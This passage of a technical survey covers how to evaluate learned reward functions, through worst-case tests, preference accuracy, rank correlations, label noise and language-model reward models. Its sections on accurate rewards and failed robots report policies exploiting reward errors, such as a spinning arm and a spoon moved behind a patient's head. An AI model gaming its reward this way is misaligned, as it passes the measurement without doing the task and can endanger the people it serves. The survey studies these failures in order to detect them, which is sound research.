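If failures occur, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on their rate. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, do this for policies that a company buys from a supplier and cannot inspect internally. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which follows directly from the binomial distribution and is valid for any number of runs. The usual textbook formula relies on a normal approximation that is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. After ten runs without a failure, for example, it gives a margin of error of zero. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, 45 runs without a failure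 show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. One failure in 45 runs would raise the limit to 8.4%.

These numbers hold only if the tester draws the environments independently from the family that matters. If 299 test offices are small variations on 20 floor plans, they provide much less evidence than 299 independently drawn offices. Environments found by searching don't count towards the total.

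### Noise in the lowest score

A tester never knows the exact expected return in each environment, only an estimate from a limited number of runs. Taking the minimum of many noisy estimates gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose reward B's policies really do earn 0.75 everywhere, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected lowest score is then:

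| Number of environments | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lowest score | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

An unchanged reward seems to get worse as the test grows. Comparing the worst-case returns of two rewards is therefore fair only if both tests used the same number of environments and the same number of runs in each.

The lowest estimate tends to be below the true worst-case return because it can't be higher than the estimate for the environment that is truly the worst, and that estimate is right on average. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives the corresponding argument for the maximum of several estimates, which tends to be too high. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) relates the bias to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

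The remedy is to use separate data to choose the worst environments and to measure performance in them. Rutherford and colleagues ran each of their policies ten times in each of 10,000 random solvable environments and selected the environments where that policy had the lowest success rates. They then ran the policy again in those environments and reported only the new results.

Rerunning the same policy is not enough to test a learned reward, because the policy may have done badly through an unlucky training run. The tester should also train new policies, with fresh seeds, in the environments where it did worst. If four out of five do well, the learned reward can lead to good behaviour there, but training on it sometimes fails, and the tester should report that too.

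The fresh result has a smaller bias in the opposite direction. It is right on average for the chosen environment, but another environment may have a lower true return, so the fresh result tends to lie above the true minimum of the test set. The original score tends to lie below that minimum, so reporting both gives a rough range.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives a performance guarantee when both the environments and the returns are known only from samples. For each sampled environment, the method calculates a lower bound on the policy's return that holds with high probability. The lowest of these bounds is the guaranteed return in new environments. A few bounds may be wrong by chance, and allowing for them makes the guarantee somewhat weaker.

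### Worst cases under 1,000 unseen dynamics

In November 2026 Villin and colleagues published one of the larger worst-case tests of learned rewards. This is the experiment described earlier, with 100 demonstrations from ten training dynamics and 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the largest shortfall in true return for each of the eight methods.

| Method | How it learns | Uniformly diverse training set | Arbitrarily diverse training set |
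|---|---|---|---|
| Active only | reward; always picks the most informative dynamics | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Two-phase | reward; takes dynamics in turn for a third of the demonstrations, then picks | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Environment design | reward; picks the dynamics with the largest expected loss | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Round-robin | reward; takes all ten dynamics in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Fixed dynamics | reward; one of the ten dynamics, chosen at random | 0.182 | 0.244 |
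| GAIL | reward; one of the ten, with a different algorithm | 0.266 | 0.961 |
| Behavioural cloning | copies the expert's actions under one of the ten | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| RIME | trains one policy to imitate the expert under varied dynamics | 0.049 | 0.245 |

Round-robin has a smaller shortfall than behavioural cloning with both kinds of training set. On the uniformly diverse sets, cloning's shortfall is almost five times as large as round-robin's. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, the shortfall is 0.196 for round-robin and 0.200 for cloning, a difference of about two standard errors.

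Cloning's results change little between the columns. It uses only one of the ten dynamics, so it hardly matters how the other nine relate to it or to each other. It also deploys the same policy under every new set of dynamics, and those come from the same random family in both columns.

Round-robin's shortfall grows about sixfold because it depends on the combined information from all ten dynamics. In an arbitrarily diverse set, some dynamics provide much the same information, while one or two provide information that the rest do not. Round-robin still allocates exactly ten demonstrations to each. The active method concentrated on dynamics that transferred well to the rest and on the most isolated one. In the uniformly diverse sets, the active method's choices were close to round-robin's, so round-robin lost little.

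Wasted demonstrations explain only part of the change, because even the active method's shortfall is more than four times as large on the arbitrarily diverse sets. The way Villin and colleagues built these sets may also contribute, though they did not test this. Their search altered dynamics by redirecting transitions to the starting state, which can make some states hard or impossible to reach in training. The unseen dynamics may lead the agent into those states.

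In both columns, cloning also had a smaller worst-case shortfall than a reward learned from a single set of dynamics. At least in this experiment, the argument that a learned reward transfers better than a policy therefore depends on having demonstrations from several environments.

A program calculated the policies and their returns exactly, so noisy estimates did not inflate the maxima. With 1,000 random dynamics, one can be 95% confident for any one learned reward that less than 0.3% of dynamics from this family would give a larger shortfall than the maximum observed. Each figure in the table is the average of 20 such maxima, so some learned rewards did worse than the table shows. The figures are not normalised, so they can be used to rank the methods but don't show how serious the failures were.

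### Sampling requirements instead of environments

In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua apply the same kind of statistics to a broader question. They treat what people want from a system as a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure of error, set of situations and threshold for acceptable error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit collisions in hazardous scenes and another might demand a full stop at stop signs. Training uses some of the requirements, and validation tests whether the system also meets fresh ones drawn at random. To apply this to a learned reward, a tester could set one requirement for each environment, that policies trained on the reward fail in at most 2% of runs there.

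Their first results concern the size of violations. A requirement that the system meets scores 0, and one that it misses scores the square of the excess, so an error 0.3 above the threshold scores 0.09. Doing better than the threshold earns nothing, which prevents success on easy requirements from making up for failure on hard ones. The aim is to estimate how much higher the average score is over all requirements than over the training requirements, to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ. A simple procedure needs

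$$N=\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples for each. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 3,506 requirements with ten examples each. Checking the training requirements takes as many examples again, for a total of about 70,000.

Each requirement needs several examples to limit a bias like the one in the lowest score. Suppose a system's true error is exactly at the threshold of one half, so its true violation is zero. With k pass-or-fail examples, the measured error will sometimes exceed the threshold by chance, so the expected score is 1/(8k) instead of 0. Adding more requirements does not remove this bias.

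A more efficient procedure checks most requirements with few examples and a small number thoroughly, which reduces the total number of examples from the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε². Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no procedure can improve on this rate in the worst case, and the number of fresh requirements must grow at the same rate. Increasing precision tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many requirements.

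Another of their theorems covers a simpler test, which the system passes only if it meets every sampled requirement. If the system exceeds the thresholds of more than 1% of all requirements by over 0.1, it will pass at most 5% of the time when tested on 600 random requirements with 35 examples each. The 600 is about twice the 299 above because a check with only 35 examples can miss a violation. For a learned reward, the test would take 21,000 training runs if every example needed a newly trained policy.

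Neither kind of test bounds the worst case. Each requirement contributes to the average in proportion to its probability, so if one comes up once in 10,000 draws, even the worst possible violation adds only 0.0001. The pass-or-fail test would miss that violation 94% of the time. Because a requirement can be even rarer, no fixed number of random draws can guarantee that the system meets them all. A guarantee would require either checking every requirement or making an extra assumption, such as that the error changes only slowly between similar environments.

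A tester can sample hazards more often than they occur in real traffic, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest. The guarantee then applies to the chosen mixture, and it holds only if the system was fixed before sampling.

### Excessive caution

One objection to worst-case tests is that they favour rewards that make agents too cautious to be useful. For example, a robot that never leaves the depot never hits a glass door, and its rate of unsafe visits is zero. If standing still earns 0 in each of the ten environments, its lowest return is also better than reward A's −0.5.

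The objection holds for a test that uses only the minimum return or the rate of unsafe visits, but maximum regret penalizes doing nothing. The idle robot's regret is at least 0.95, because the results for reward A show that a return of 0.95 was achievable in nine environments. Reward B's regret could be as low as 0.20, which would be much better than standing still.

Reward A still has a higher maximum regret than the idle robot, at least 1.25, even though the robot using it delivers parcels in nine environments out of ten. Maximum regret depends on only one environment per reward and ignores how often each loss occurs. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes a related weakness. If an agent cannot avoid a large regret in some environments, for example because it cannot see where the goal is, two policies can have the same maximum regret even though one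 does much better everywhere else.

GS and colleagues address caution more directly by counting a run as a failure if the agent breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete the task. Otherwise, an agent could avoid all violations by ending each run immediately. Suppose a cautious policy breaks no limits in 100 runs but completes only 40 deliveries, while a less cautious one completes 98 and breaks a limit in 5 of those. The cautious policy has a failure rate of 60% and the other 7%. This measure gives a late parcel and an injured pedestrian the same weight, so severe accidents still need a separate count.

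A company can also use both measures by setting a floor for the worst-case return, based on what it could accept in a single environment, and then picking the reward with the highest average among those that stay above the floor. With a floor of −0.1, reward A is excluded, and reward B is chosen because its average return is 0.75, compared with 0 for the idle robot.

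## Accuracy at predicting preferences between held-out trajectories

Training a new policy in every held-out environment is slow, and on a real robot it can be dangerous. Preference-prediction accuracy is easier to measure because it requires only pairs of trajectories ranked by the true reward or a human judge. The next section covers how well this accuracy predicts the behaviour of a policy trained on the learned reward.

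### Accuracy and rank correlation

Let $\tau^+$ be the better trajectory in a pair, $\tau^-$ the worse one, and $\hat G$ the return under the learned reward. For N pairs,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[\hat G(\tau^+)>\hat G(\tau^-)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat G(\tau^+)=\hat G(\tau^-)\big]\Big)$$

Each bracketed term equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so a correct order scores one point and a tie scores half a point, the average score from a coin toss. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy this way. Without the half point for ties, a reward that scores everything 0 would get either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the code used "greater than" or "at least".

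Human judges also declare ties, and this formula has no place for them. A tester who uses it has to drop those pairs and should say how many there were. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, keeps them. It is a version of Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree:

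$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the judge and the learned reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only under the judge's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

If there are no ties, accuracy is P/(P + Q), and

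$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

An accuracy of 96.6% is therefore equivalent to a coefficient of 0.932, and an accuracy of 75% to a coefficient of 0.5. The two measures are easy to misread side by side, because a coefficient of 0.5 may sound like a weak relationship even though the reward ranks three out of four pairs correctly.

Accuracy and Kendall's tau-b are no longer equivalent when there are ties. If a learned reward orders six pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and ties two more that the judge did not tie, its accuracy is 70%, counting each tie as half correct. Doubling that and subtracting one gives 0.4, which is Kendall's tau-a, while tau-b is 4/√(10 × 8), or about 0.45. Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs and tau-b does not, so a report should name the variant it uses.

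Muslimani and colleagues also apply the coefficient to gambles between trajectories. In their example, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward's ranking matches human preferences in five of the six possible comparisons, which gives a coefficient of 0.67.

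The reward ranks the three plain trajectories correctly, so a test without the gamble would have given a perfect score. The gamble shows that the penalty for a crash is too small. It would have to be worse than −90 for the reward to correctly rank parking higher.

### Choosing the trajectories

Preference accuracy applies only to the kind of trajectory pairs tested. Expert trajectories contain few failures, and random policies seldom get close to the goal, so neither source alone is enough to test whether the reward ranks a success above a near miss.

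*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* takes 500 trajectories, ranging from clumsy to skilled, from policy checkpoints saved at various stages of training on the true reward. However, a policy trained on the true reward is not trained to exploit errors in the learned one. In the feeding task described earlier, such a policy would be unlikely to bring the spoon behind the patient's head, so the test could miss that error in the learned reward.

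Muslimani and colleagues suggest using agents partly trained on several different rewards, which behave badly in more varied ways. They tried this in a small gridworld where an agent has to find food and water. Coefficients calculated from 12 trajectories were highly correlated with those from 1,200. The reward in this gridworld depends on only a few simple variables, so a handful of trajectories can expose most errors. Testing a reward that takes camera images as input would probably require many more.

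Trajectories from policies optimised on the learned reward are the most likely to contain behaviour that it scores too highly. Producing them requires some of the policy training this test was meant to avoid, but a few policies can supply many pairs. Accuracy on these pairs belongs in a separate row of the report, because pooling them with thousands of ordinary pairs would hide it.

### Shared start states

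Both trajectories in a pair should begin in the same state. Potential shaping changes a reward without changing which policy is best, so a fair test should not penalise a learned reward for it. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two trajectories only if they share a start state or the same distribution of start states.

Preference accuracy can be misleading when the two trajectories start in different states. In the five-cell corridor, the coin is in cell 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the shaped reward gives cell 4 a potential of 10. One agent starts in cell 4 and steps onto the coin, for a true return of 1 and a shaped return of 1 − 10 = −9. Another starts in cell 3 and walks to the empty left end, for a return of 0 under both rewards. The shaped reward wrongly ranks the second trajectory above the first, although a policy trained on it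 would behave perfectly.

The proof covers trajectories that continue forever. If the tester cuts them into short clips, the potential of the last state no longer cancels. A clip that goes from cell 3 to cell 4 and stops there includes a credit of 9 that the agent would have lost on leaving cell 4. Whole trajectories are therefore safer than clips when the learned reward may contain shaping.

### Easy and hard pairs

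Suppose a learned reward ranks 98% of pairs correctly when the two true returns are far apart and 60% when they are close. Its accuracy is 94.2% on a test set with nine easy pairs for every hard one, and 79% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Both figures are correct, but comparing accuracies from papers that used different mixtures would be misleading.

When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, the tester can group the pairs by the gap in true return and report accuracy for each group. Otherwise, the tester can group them using coarse grades such as "failed", "partly successful" and "successful". Pairs of one success and one failure are usually easy to rank. An agent that already succeeds most of the time has to choose between behaviours of similar value, so accuracy on easy pairs alone is weak evidence of how well the learned reward will guide the agent late in training.

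Pairs can also be easy to rank for reasons unrelated to quality. If failed attempts run until a time limit, a model can identify them by their length. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reduces every video to eight frames to prevent this.

### The ceiling set by noisy labels

When the labels contain errors, even the true reward disagrees with some of them. A Bradley-Terry judge picks the better of two trajectories only 73% of the time when their returns differ by one point, so the true reward would agree with only about 73% of the labels on such pairs, and no learned reward can be expected to do better. When the returns differ by three points, this limit rises to 95%. If half the pairs differ by one point and half by three, the limit is 84%, and a learned reward with 82% accuracy is close to the best possible result.

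If every label has the same chance e of being wrong, and the learned reward's errors are unrelated to the judge's, one can correct for the noise:

$$\text{accuracy against the true order}=\frac{\text{agreement with labels}-e}{1-2e}$$

With e = 27%, a reward that agrees with 65% of labels has the true order right in about 83% of pairs.

A tester can estimate e by showing the same pairs to two judges. Their rate of agreement is lower than the ceiling because either judge can make a mistake. Two judges who are each right 73% of the time agree on only 61% of pairs, so a tester who took 61% as the ceiling would wrongly conclude that a reward with 70% accuracy had exceeded it, when the true ceiling is 73%.

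Real labelling error rates vary from pair to pair. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a judge who easily distinguishes very different trajectories but struggles with similar ones. They prove that a training objective based on the coefficient has the same best solution with noisy labels as with clean ones, in the limit of a very sharp objective, as long as every label is more likely to be right than wrong. Under the same condition on test labels, a reward that orders every pair correctly still has the highest expected accuracy.

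Noise can, however, change the ranking of two imperfect rewards. Suppose one reward gets ten pairs wrong, all so close that the judge errs on them 45% of the time, while another gets five clear pairs wrong, on which the judge errs 5% of the time. Each mistake on a close pair lowers the expected number of agreements with the judge by 0.1, and each mistake on a clear pair lowers it by 0.9. The first reward loses 1 expected agreement and the second loses 4.5, so the first scores higher despite making twice as many mistakes. The first reward may be the better choice if mistakes on close pairs matter less, but a tester who has the true reward should also report accuracy against clean labels.

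### New trajectories, new tasks and new environments

Like mazes from new random seeds, new recordings from a training environment show only whether the reward depends on details of particular examples. Testing whether the reward can score a goal absent from its training data requires new tasks, and testing the kinds of shift described earlier requires new scenes, robots or cameras.

In *Event2Reward* (October 2026), Nie, Fan and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to compare two videos of the same task and pick the successful one. The tasks came from LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household jobs such as putting two moka pots on a stove. They then tested the model on new recordings of the same ten tasks, with 46 successful and 93 failed attempts. Pairing every success with every failure within each task gave 433 pairs, and the model picked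 the successful video in 417 of them (96.3%).

This accuracy is for a variant built for comparison, not for Event2Reward, the reward that the paper recommends. It was measured on a part of the variant that takes in both videos at once. A different part supplied the rewards for policy training.

Part of the model takes both videos as input, so its answer can depend on their order, which cannot happen with a reward that scores each trajectory separately. The researchers ran every pair again with the videos swapped, and the model got 414 right. Across both runs, it was right 92.6% of the time when the successful video came first and 99.3% when it came second.

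In March 2026, Liang and colleagues tested robot reward models under much larger shifts. Their model, Robometer, estimates from a video how much of a task the robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They collected a test set at three academic institutions, with scenes and camera angles that were new to all the models and some robots that were new to Robometer. They then checked whether each model's estimates at the end of the videos ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task in the right order.

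Robometer's rank correlation was 0.64 in the paper's table and 0.66 in its text. The best competing model, RoboReward-4B, got 0.50. If no pairs were tied, correlations of 0.64 and 0.50 correspond to accuracies of 82% and 75%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and it gives the size of the test set as 976 trajectories in one place and 571 in another.

The drop from 96% to 82% does not measure the effect of the new scenes, because the models, training data and types of pairs also differed. Nie and colleagues compared only successes with failures, while Liang and colleagues also included suboptimal attempts, which are harder to rank. Isolating the effect of a shift would require testing the same reward on equally hard pairs from both settings.

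Liang and colleagues come closer to this in another experiment, on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections. Robometer's rank correlation on RoboFAC was 0.44 without any training on it and 0.80 after further training on it, which corresponds to a rise in accuracy from about 72% to 90%. Much of the original error therefore came from unfamiliar data rather than from pairs that no model could rank.

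They also varied how they trained their model. In the table, "progress" is the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos, and "ranking" is the rank correlation across attempts of different quality.

| Training | Progress, new tasks | Ranking, new tasks | Progress, new scenes | Ranking, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
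| Progress labels and preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

In the new scenes, all three versions score equally well on successful videos, where a model can score highly by predicting steady progress whatever the robot does. Only the ranking test shows that the version trained on progress labels alone ranks about a third of the pairs incorrectly.

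The high ranking score of 0.92 was measured on new tasks but not on new kinds of failure. In both the training and the test tasks, the researchers simulated failures by adding random noise to demonstrated actions.

### Pairs that share trajectories

The 433 pairs in the test by Nie and colleagues came from only 139 trajectories. In one task, 4 successes and 31 failures gave 124 pairs. A large error on one of those successes could have made the model wrong on 31 pairs, or 7% of the test. The pairs are therefore not independent, and a formula that treats them as independent gives a confidence interval that is too narrow.

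Nie and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Within each task, draw as many successful trajectories as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the failures.
2. Give each pair a weight equal to the number of times its success was drawn multiplied by the number of times its failure was drawn.
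3. Recalculate the accuracy for each task and average over the ten tasks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The average accuracy, with every task weighted equally, was 95.0%, with an interval from 89.9% to 99.0%. This interval is about 40% wider than the one obtained by incorrectly treating the pairs as independent, which would run from roughly 91.8% to 98.2%.

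Using all the pairs and resampling trajectories is better than using each trajectory only once, which would leave at most 41 independent pairs in this data set and waste most of the information.

The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when there are few trajectories. In five of the ten tasks the model made no mistakes, so every resample also contained none and the interval was 100% to 100%. One of these tasks had only four successes and two failures. Nie and colleagues point out that such an interval reflects the absence of observed errors rather than certainty.

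The intervals also cover only one trained model and these ten tasks, so they leave out variation between training runs. To support a claim about new environments, the tester has to resample whole environments, because trajectories from the same kitchen share its lighting, layout and objects.

### Reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model scores a response to a prompt. Each test pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, which plays the part of the shared start state. Razin and colleagues compared two designs. An *explicit* reward model adds a small output layer, which turns the language model's internal representation of the response into a score. An *implicit* one has no such layer and calculates the score from probabilities:

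$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training and β a fixed constant. A response scores highly if training made it more probable. Lin and colleagues observed in 2024 that implicit rewards tend to be less accurate on unseen data, and Razin and colleagues wanted to find out why.

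They trained both designs on the same preferences, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One training set was general chat and the other was mathematics. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | new chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
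| Chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | new mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit and implicit rewards are about equally accurate on new mathematics pairs. On mathematics from another benchmark, the explicit rewards are almost perfect, while the implicit ones are close to chance. But among rewards trained on chat, the implicit ones did better on mathematics and code, so neither design is better under every shift.

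The explanation is that the implicit models are more sensitive to wording. In a simpler experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both designs then ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had reversed their preference on the paraphrases.

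This can happen because the probabilities of all possible next words sum to one. Training that makes "yes" more likely at some point in a response can therefore make "certainly" less likely there, and an implicit reward, which is computed from these probabilities, then gives "certainly" a lower score. The explicit models tend to represent sentences with similar meanings similarly internally, so what they learned about one wording carried over to another.

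Accuracy does not show whether a reward model's confidence is justified. A model is well *calibrated* if, among the pairs where the Bradley-Terry formula gives one response a 90% chance of being better, that response is better about 90% of the time. Under distribution shift, accuracy can fall while the gaps between scores stay just as wide, so the formula still gives 90% for pairs that the model ranks correctly far less often.

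Cross-entropy is a common measure that penalises such errors. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A correct answer at 90% confidence scores 0.11 and a wrong one scores 2.30, while giving each option 50% in every pair gives an average of 0.69. The video comparison model of Nie and colleagues averaged 0.105 across the ten tasks, but 0.448 in its worst task.

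Razin and colleagues also report the average gap between the scores of two responses, divided by the spread of scores in each test set. For explicit models trained on chat, this gap fell only from 1.01 to 0.98 when the responses were reworded, although accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points. Because the gaps were rescaled separately for each test set, judging whether the models were overconfident would require the original scores.

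### Reporting the result

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pairs from two environments and sorts them by the gap in true return:

| Environment | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 98% of 400 pairs | 78% of 100 pairs |
| Office | 96% of 400 pairs | 45% of 100 pairs |

The overall accuracy is 89.9%, but the reward does no better than guessing on close pairs in the office. The accuracy for the lowest-scoring group should therefore appear next to the overall figure. Each cell should also include the number of separate trajectories, an interval based on resampling them and, if the labels are noisy, the highest accuracy that the noise allows.

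In the test by Nie and colleagues, the group with the lowest accuracy was a task at 70%. It had only ten pairs, from two successes and five failures, and the interval for its accuracy ran from 20% to 100%. With the videos swapped, accuracy on the same task was 90%. Although a group this small can show where to look for a problem, it has too few pairs to establish that one exists. The lowest of many accuracies also tends to be too low by chance, as does the lowest return among many environments, so the next step is to collect new trajectories for that group and measure its accuracy again.

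## When preference accuracy and policy return disagree

Suppose a learned reward ranks 1,000 trajectories from the same start state correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. The misplaced trajectory belongs to 999 of the 499,500 pairs, and the reward gets all 999 wrong. Its preference-prediction accuracy is still 99.8%, and its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the rank correlation introduced in the last section, is 0.996. But if an agent can choose any of the 1,000 trajectories, a policy fully trained on this reward will choose the worst one.

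A smaller test would probably miss the error. A random sample of 60 trajectories has a 94% chance of leaving out the misplaced one, in which case accuracy would be 100%. If the sample included it, accuracy would be 96.7%, which most testers would still consider good.

A reward with low preference accuracy can also produce a policy with high return. If a reward ranks the best of 1,000 trajectories first and the other 999 in reverse order, its accuracy is 0.2%, but a policy trained on it behaves perfectly.

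### Accurate rewards and failed robots

In 2022 Tien and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in rewards learned from data. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained an expert on the true reward and varied how often it acted at random, from never to always. This gave 324 trajectories of very different quality. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of these trajectories without error. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

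They then froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it for a million steps, with three random seeds. The table compares these policies with ones trained on the true reward. The last two columns give each policy's return under the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned return of learned-reward policy | Learned return of true-reward policy |
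|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In the reaching task, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with a high true reward had slightly higher speeds, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The learned reward correctly scored a trajectory with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but the spinning arm collected enough of the bonus to outscore both.

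In the feeding task, the signed-difference error described in the first section led the robot to move the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. In the scratching task, where the robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm, it held the tool near the right spot while turning the last section of its own arm in circles. The learned reward for scratching put too much weight on the movements of two joints and also relied on a signed difference.

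The last two columns show that in all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward had a higher learned return than the policy trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm was not the problem. In HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, it was. With the largest data set, the learned reward ranked 99.7% of validation pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 33% of runs, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward also had the higher learned return, 816 compared with 191. Training had therefore failed to find behaviour with a high learned return, which mostly explains the low success rate. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah's reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

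More training data raised preference accuracy in all three tasks but did not reliably improve behaviour. As the number of training pairs grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the feeding robot's success rate rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%, but the scratching robot's never exceeded 1.3%. In the reaching task, going from the smallest data set to the largest raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

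### Why the measures separate

Training searches for high learned return, so it tends to find errors that make bad behaviour score highly. If a learned reward is right about nearly everything but scores one trajectory in 1,000 far too highly, such trajectories appear in only about 0.2% of random pairs, so preference accuracy hardly changes. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 16 random trajectories has a 1.6% chance of encountering one. The chance is 63% with 1,000 trajectories and nearly 100% with 10,000. Real training is more directed than random sampling, so it can find rare errors sooner.

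A policy can also increase a small error by moving far outside the range of the data. Suppose the learned reward in the reaching task were 1 for touching the target plus 0.01 for each unit of speed. If speeds in the test data ran from 0 to 10, the speed bonus would be at most 0.1 and would change the order only of close pairs. An arm spinning at 200 units without touching the target would earn 2.

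Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. The distance depends on which states and actions are used to compute it. In one experiment, they compared a larger and a smaller reward network. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the reward's training data (0.210 compared with 0.233), so a test on that data would have favoured it. But it was further from the true reward on the states that policies visited during their own training (0.707 compared with 0.598).

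Test sets also contain few pairs that a well-trained policy has to distinguish. If the six levels of randomness were equally common in the robot test sets, ten of the 60 trajectories came from the expert acting without random steps, and only 45 of the 1,770 pairs (2.5%) compared two such trajectories. No pair compared an expert trajectory with one from a policy trained on the learned reward. In each of the three tasks, the learned reward ranked the wrong policy higher, so one such pair would have exposed the fault.

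Preference accuracy counts every error equally, no matter how serious it is. Suppose two learned rewards for a delivery robot each misorder one pair in 100. One ranks a 61-second trip above a 60-second trip, and the other ranks a trip through a glass door above a safe one. Both rewards are 99% accurate, but the second error is much more serious.

The sizes of the learned scores do not affect preference accuracy, but they can affect training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof, by some of the same researchers, that a policy learns slowly when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's responses. Two reward models that rank every response identically can therefore differ in how well they train a policy in the time available.

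### Selecting responses and training on them

Developers use reward models for language models in two main ways. In *best-of-N selection*, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning instead uses the scores to update the language model over many rounds. Preference accuracy has so far predicted the results of best-of-N selection better than those of reinforcement learning.

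*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its selections was 0.87.

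They then used PPO to train policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Because this mismatch depends on which policy is being trained, a reward model's benchmark score cannot reveal it.

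The policy scores may also be too high, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. This hides any later decline. A developer would need a reliable test of the policy's real quality to choose a checkpoint the same way.

Best-of-16 selection is closer to an accuracy test than training is. It leaves the policy unchanged, so the responses stay similar to those in a benchmark. If the reward model badly overrates a rare response, 16 candidates will seldom include it, but training can make it common.

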